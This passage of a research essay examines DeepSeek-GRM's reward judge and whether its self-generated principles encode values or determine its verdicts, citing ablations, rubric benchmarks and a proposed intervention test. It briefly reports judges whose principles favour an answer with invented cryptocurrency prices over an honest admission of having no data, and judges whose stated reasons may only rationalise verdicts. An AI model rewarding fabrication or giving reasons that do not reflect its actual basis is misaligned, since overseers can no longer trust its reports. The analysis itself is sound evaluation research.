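Those habits don't all come from Gemma. Before reinforcement learning, the judge had already learned to imitate V2.5's judgements and had trained on more than a million of DeepSeek's in-house instruction examples. It would have learned something about harm from any refusals in those examples. The choice of base model seems to matter little on clear-cut cases. After fine-tuning alone, the judge based on Gemma scored 87.0 on Reward Bench's Safety section, while the much larger ones based on DeepSeek's own models scored 87.8 and 88.3.

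### Values from people at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's staff can also introduce values directly. They wrote the general criteria, selected and relabelled the preference data, and may have given V3 "constitutional inputs". Users of DeepSeek-GRM can introduce values by supplying their own principles, and the format allows ones such as "never present a guess as current data".

The clearest statement of DeepSeek's values may be the unpublished safety guidelines behind R1's separate safety model. Having a separate model suggests that DeepSeek didn't rely on the helpfulness judge's criteria to teach R1 about harm.

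Liu and colleagues treat the training data as a source of values. Their ethics statement warns that automatically generated principles could perpetuate or amplify biases if that data is toxic, and it recommends keeping people involved in oversight.

### Values or reliability

The best argument that the principles carry values starts from the harmlessness scores. Judges that write down criteria recognise harmful answers far better than scalar models trained on nearly the same labels. These judges write their principles first, and the rest of their output depends on them. On this view, the published examples look neutral only because their queries are neutral. A principle about harm, written in response to a dangerous request, would state a priority that a scalar model expresses only as a number. The choice of which ordinary qualities to list can also express values, as when a judge's criteria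 include a risk warning that the user never requested.

The best argument that the principles mainly improve reliability is that every part of SPCT selects them for agreement with labels. SPCT keeps a principle if it helps the judge pick the response the labels favor, regardless of the principle's moral content. Data from mathematics made the judge better at safety questions. In the one published example where honesty conflicts with compliance, the judge wrote nothing about honesty, which it should have done if its principles contained its values.

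The second case has more direct support. The evidence supports the view that some of the judge's values are unstated, because it prefers safe answers under a prompt that never mentions safety. A person who read only the prompt and the published principles would miss this preference, which affects the scores. The harmlessness scores show that judges do better when they write principles and critiques, but not that those principles are about harm, and DeepSeek has published no judgement of a harmful request.

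### What DeepSeek discloses about V4

The same question is harder to examine in DeepSeek's current models because *DeepSeek-V4* contains no text from the rubrics that guide the model's judge. The paper attributes the small need for human annotations to the model's use of "its own logic to generalize across complex tasks". If so, a few labels set the direction and the model's existing habits determine the rest, so the pretrained model would have a larger role than in DeepSeek-GRM.

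In a separate model card for V4, dated April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) lists the architecture, licences and intended uses, such as answering questions and general agent tasks. For the stage after pretraining, DeepSeek writes only that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", and that a small portion of them may be based on user input. The card doesn't mention values, harmlessness or the criteria for rewards.

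## Whether the principles determine the judgement

DeepSeek-GRM generates its principles after processing the answers, so the principles may guide its scores or merely suit an answer it would have scored highly anyway. The text could look the same either way. Anyone who uses the principles to predict what a policy will learn from the rewards needs to know how much the principles influenced the scores.

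The principles may cause the verdict, so that a different list would have produced a different winner. They may give the model a standard that makes it more consistent in reaching a verdict it would usually reach anyway. Or they may justify a verdict that the model has in effect already reached. Changing the list would have a different effect in each case.

| If the principles | Remove them | Swap in another list | Reverse one principle |
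|---|---|---|---|
| cause the verdict | Many verdicts change | Verdicts change wherever the two lists favour different answers | Scores move towards the answer the edit favours |
| steady the verdict | Single judgements vary more, but a vote over many picks much the same winners | Little change if the new list is sensible | Little change except in close cases |
| justify the verdict | No change | No change | Scores stay the same, and the critique finds another way to reach them |

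A judge could do all of these on different questions, so the evidence can only show how much of each is going on.

### Removing the principles

Liu and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek-GRM that writes no principles.

| | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement, with principles | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| One judgement, without | 82.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
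| Eight votes, with principles | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| Eight votes, without | 83.0 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Accuracy fell on every benchmark, and the overall loss of 2.4 points is about twice what reinforcement learning added to the fine-tuned judge. The drop is hard to explain if the principles only justify a verdict already reached.

With eight votes, the gap between judging with and without principles grew slightly, to 2.6 points. If leaving out the principles only made the judgements more erratic, voting would have averaged out much of the extra variation and narrowed the gap. So the judge without principles seems to make more errors that recur from vote to vote. The comparison isn't perfect, because the single judgements used temperature 0 and the votes used 0.5.

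The loss could also come from the judge writing less before it scores when it skips the principles, since a language model often does better when it can write more first. A fair control would have the judge write something of the same length with no criteria in it, such as a summary of each answer, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. They also don't say whether they retrained the judge without principles or only stopped it from writing them. If they only stopped it, some of the loss could come from the unfamiliar format.

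The accuracies also don't show how many verdicts the principles changed. On pairs of answers, a loss of 2.4 points could mean that 2.4% of verdicts went from right to wrong and none went the other way. It could also mean that 12.4% went from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, in which case the principles changed 22.4% of verdicts. Comparing the two sets of verdicts item by item would show how many changed.

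### Giving one judge another's principles

Liu and colleagues also gave judges principles taken from other judges. The table gives accuracy on Chat Hard and on IFEval, a part of PPE that tests whether answers obey checkable instructions.

| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Its own, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
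| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Its own | 78.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | GPT-4o's, filtered | 77.0 | 58.5 |

DeepSeek-GRM's principles helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-4o's own principles did, even after GPT-4o's were filtered using the labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-GRM's principles are robust and transferable.

But DeepSeek-GRM saw both answers when it wrote the principles. A principle such as "Includes a worked example" comes close to choosing an answer if only one of them includes one. GPT-4o may therefore have been picking up DeepSeek-GRM's verdicts along with its principles, and its score of 78.1 on Chat Hard is almost the same as DeepSeek-GRM's own 78.3. GPT-4o's errors would help to test this. If the principles reveal DeepSeek-GRM's verdicts, GPT-4o should start to misjudge items that it had judged correctly alone and that DeepSeek-GRM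 gets wrong.

Other methods have a stronger form of this problem. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes generating rubrics by contrasting the chosen answer with the rejected one, then keeping the rubrics that reproduce the preference label. A rubric made this way can indirectly encode which answer was chosen.

The last row of the table fits least well with the idea that the principles determine the judgement. GPT-4o's filtered principles contained some information about the labels, so a judge that simply followed them should have improved. Instead, they made DeepSeek-GRM 1.3 points worse on both tests. DeepSeek-GRM seems to work slightly better from criteria in its own words.

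These differences are small, and Chat Hard has only a few hundred pairs. Swapping one list of principles for another never changed either judge's score by more than about three points, which suggests that the principles steady or justify the judgement more than they cause it. But every list was a sensible attempt at the same question, so most of them probably favoured the same answer. Liu and colleagues did not test an unsuitable list or one that favoured the opposite answer.

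### Where the errors arise

Liu and colleagues looked at ten of DeepSeek-GRM's errors on each benchmark. In most cases they found nothing wrong with the principles, but the critiques were wrong because the judge had miscounted, missed a pattern or lacked expert knowledge. Sometimes the weights led to the wrong result.

A sound list of principles often leads to a wrong verdict, so much of the judgement must be made after the list is complete. The sample is small and contains only wrong verdicts, so it is limited evidence about the effect of the principles. They would still matter if the lists behind correct verdicts were much better than the ones in this sample.

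The published JavaScript judgements also suggest that much is decided after the principles are written. Two of them share the same criteria and weights but give different scores. In the two judgements that also include marks on the prompt's general criteria, each overall score is within half a point of the plain average of those marks. For example, marks of 8, 6, 8 and 8 go with a score of 7. These scores can therefore be explained without the criteria the model generated.

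In the cryptocurrency case, the principles favoured the answer with invented prices, while the scores favoured the answer that admitted having no data. The verdict would have been worse if the principles had determined it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that automatically generated rubrics can favour answers that go beyond the available evidence over honest ones, although it leaves open whether all its labels are correct.

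### One fixed rubric for all the answers

Feng and colleagues directly tested whether a rubric makes a judge more consistent, using judges other than DeepSeek-GRM. For each of 650 questions, the judge compared all 15 pairs of six answers, in both orders. In one condition, the judge first wrote a rubric for the question and then used it for every pair.

Judging with a rubric reduced the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts by 16.1%. It also reduced by 11.0% the number of verdicts that would have to change to make the full ranking consistent. Feng and colleagues infer that judges without a rubric shift their criteria from pair to pair.

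The effect is modest. A judge that contradicted itself on 40% of pairs would still contradict itself on about 34%. DeepSeek-GRM may also benefit less, because a fixed rubric would remove the variety of principles that its voting is meant to combine. However, when DeepSeek-GRM scores a group of answers at once, it applies one list of principles to all of them.

### Rubrics written by people

The effects are much larger when the criteria come from outside the judge. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge by appearance. In many pairs, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.

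Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks for each question without seeing the answers. Two annotators worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The checks include requirements the user never stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people.

Zhang and colleagues then compared three conditions, keeping the judge's model and settings the same: no rubric, a rubric the judge wrote itself, and the human rubric. Judges without a rubric scored roughly 40% to 50%, and those that wrote their own scored about 58%. Human rubrics added another 27 points. Extra computation kept helping judges with a human rubric but soon stopped helping those that wrote their own.

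*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives newer results on the same benchmark. Three models, one of them GPT-5.4, scored between 59.0% and 60.3% with self-written rubrics, so a stronger model hardly helped. One of these judges scored 24.1 points higher with human rubrics. A new method of generating rubrics reduced that gap to 0.3 points, though human rubrics still better captured when an answer should refuse or include a safety warning.

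This is the best evidence that written criteria can change a judge's verdict, because the criteria changed while the answers and the judge stayed the same. The pairs were chosen to exploit judges' preference for long, polished answers, and a human rubric led judges to choose the plainer answer instead. The effect is partly due to this choice of pairs, and would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample.

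The self-written rubrics are the closer match for DeepSeek-GRM, which also generates its own principles. Writing a rubric can help a judge apply criteria it has already learned, but it can't add a requirement the judge would never have generated.

The wording of the criteria may matter too. A criterion such as "includes rest breaks" leaves little room for interpretation, but most of DeepSeek-GRM's published principles are more like "clarity", which two judges can easily disagree about. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, verdicts that depended on hard rules were right 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 43% to 50% for those that depended on broader principles. The verdicts based on principles may simply have involved more difficult cases, since the rules alone had not decided them.

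### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also choose the correct answer while giving reasons that have little to do with why it is better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens, using pairs of answers for which human experts had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into points. Each judge had to list five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict, and another model counted how many of the experts' points the judge had found.

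Even the best of the 19 models found only about 40% of the experts' points. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of them.

One case involves advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models correctly preferred the second answer. o3 identified that the first broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini credited the second answer for its emoji and its heading, which claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length and identified none of the experts' four points.

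SPCT would give both judgements the same reward of +1. Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons less like those of the experts. They therefore multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of expert points, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four expert points, the judge finds two of them, and its verdict is correct. If the matches are its first and third reasons, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If they are its fourth and fifth, the reward is about 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero in both cases.

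This training raised agreement with the experts' reasons from 25% to 37%. It also improved accuracy on two benchmarks by 3 and 7 points over training on verdicts alone, so better reasons seem to lead to better verdicts. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a related method that needs no expert explanations. The method compares sampled judgements that share the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer those with sounder reasons. It raised accuracy by as much as 14.8 points, counting a verdict as correct only if it stayed correct when the answers swapped places.

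Neither result shows that a judge's stated reasons are false. o3-mini may really have chosen the second answer because of its emoji. Agreement with experts measures whether the reasons are good, but a judge can still base its verdict on a bad reason.

### Editing a criterion

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing whether the principles determine the judgement. Its judge receives a rubric and reasons in a sequence of vectors instead of written text. The researchers used 398 pairs of answers and three versions of each rubric: the original, a paraphrase, and one with a criterion edited to favour a particular answer.

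The edit shifted the judge's preference towards that answer by 4.58 log-odds on average. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so this shift would raise an undecided judge's probability of choosing the answer from 50% to 99%.

The researchers then kept the original rubric in the prompt but replaced the judge's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced under the edited rubric. This alone shifted the preference by 2.75, enough to take an undecided judge to 94%. Much of the rubric's effect therefore came through the reasoning, as expected if the judge uses its reasoning to reach a decision.

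DeepSeek-GRM's own principles may not have this much influence, because this rubric came from outside and the judge was a different model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes another judge, RewardAnything, which is trained specifically to apply whatever principles the user supplies. SPCT, by contrast, does not reward the model for following a list of principles.

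A harder test would give a judge a principle that conflicts with its usual standards, such as "prefer an answer with an invented figure to an admission of ignorance". If the judge followed it, the principle would be overriding those standards. RubricBench doesn't test this, because its human-written rubrics are always meant to favour the better answer.

### Different lists that fit the same labels

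Very different lists of principles can predict the same verdicts, so a list that predicts the judge's verdicts does not necessarily determine them. Suppose the label favours answer A in each of the following pairs.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? (for a ten-year-old) | Two plain sentences | A page about Rayleigh's formula |
| What is this share worth today? | One line admitting it has no live data | A long table of invented prices |
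| What is 17 × 23? | "391" | Ten lines of working that end in 381 |

One list contains "make no false claims" and "suit the reader". Another contains "be brief" and "avoid tables and formulas". Both lists favour A in all three pairs. A judge that always picks the shorter answer could therefore generate the first list, match all three labels and earn the full reward under SPCT. Its principles would predict all its verdicts without having caused any of them. A fourth pair, with a long correct answer and a short wrong one, would reveal that the judge was going by length.

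Three pairs have only 2³ = 8 possible patterns of winners, so among any nine lists that always pick a winner, at least two must agree on every pair. More pairs rule out more lists, but in practice no list fits the labels closely, so many can fit about equally well.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied this problem on three sets of preference data with six language models. A model read labelled pairs and proposed principles that might explain the labels. A judge then used the list of principles to predict labels it had not seen, and was right 64.5% of the time. Different ways of finding principles produced quite different lists that predicted the labels about equally well.

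Clifford and colleagues also tested how far the list of principles determines the judgement. In one condition, a language model judge read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, the answer favoured by most of the principles won. With the same principles, the two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs, which rose to 78% with clearer principles. They conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge rather than the list, because the judge decides which principles matter and may add criteria of its own.

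A list of principles can also leave their order of priority undecided, as in Buyl and colleagues' example of the tired user. The weights DeepSeek-GRM assigns to its principles don't determine that order, because its scores need not follow the weights.

Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models applied the same principle to the same pair of answers, they favoured the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model did it twice. GPT-4o may therefore have interpreted DeepSeek-GRM's principles differently from DeepSeek-GRM itself.

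### The missing test on DeepSeek-GRM

Liu and colleagues never edited a principle while keeping the answers the same, but other researchers could run this test on the released model.

1. Choose 200 pairs in which the answers have different strengths, such as one that is accurate and one that is friendly.
2. Let DeepSeek-GRM write its principles for each pair, and save them.
3. Make three more versions of each list: a paraphrase, one with two weights exchanged, and a list from an unrelated question.
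4. Put each version where the model's own list would go, and let the model write the critique and scores 32 times, with each answer first in half of them.

This takes 25,600 judgements. The main result is the change in the gap between the two scores, with the paraphrase as the baseline:

$$E = \big(\bar S_A - \bar S_B\big)_{\text{edited}} - \big(\bar S_A - \bar S_B\big)_{\text{paraphrased}}$$

Suppose the list weights correctness at 10% and friendliness at 40%, and the edit swaps the two weights. Answer A deserves 9 for correctness and 4 for friendliness, answer B deserves 4 and 9, and both deserve 7 on everything else. If the model applied the weights exactly, A would go from 6.0 to 7.5 and B from 7.5 to 6.0, so $E$ would be 3. A measured value near 3 would mean that the weights control the scores, while a value of 0.3 would mean that they have about a tenth of the effect they would have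 if applied exactly.

If the gap varies between judgements with a standard deviation of 2 points, 32 judgements of each version would estimate $E$ for one pair with a standard error of 0.5. Averaging over 200 pairs would reduce this to about 0.04 if the effect is similar for all of them, so even a weak influence would be detectable.

Replacing the principles with an unrelated list helps show whether they only make the scores more consistent. If the scores vary more but their averages stay the same, the model needs relevant principles to score consistently but bases its verdict on something else. If neither editing the principles nor replacing them changes the scores, they are probably only a justification for the verdict.

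Researchers could also keep the list of principles and change an answer, for example by adding a factual error to answer A. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compares rubrics with such edits. It changes an answer to meet or violate one rubric, then measures how the score under another rubric changes. With DeepSeek-GRM, researchers could test whether a new error lowers the score more when correctness has a weight of 40% than when it has 10%.

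A large $E$ would show that the principles can change the scores, but the model might normally choose principles that support a preference it already has. To check this, researchers could ask the model for scores right after it reads the answers, before it writes anything else. If these scores nearly always pick the final winner, the principles rarely change the verdict. Researchers could also have the model write its principles from the question alone. If this changes the principles and the winner often changes with them, the model has probably been fitting its criteria to the answers.
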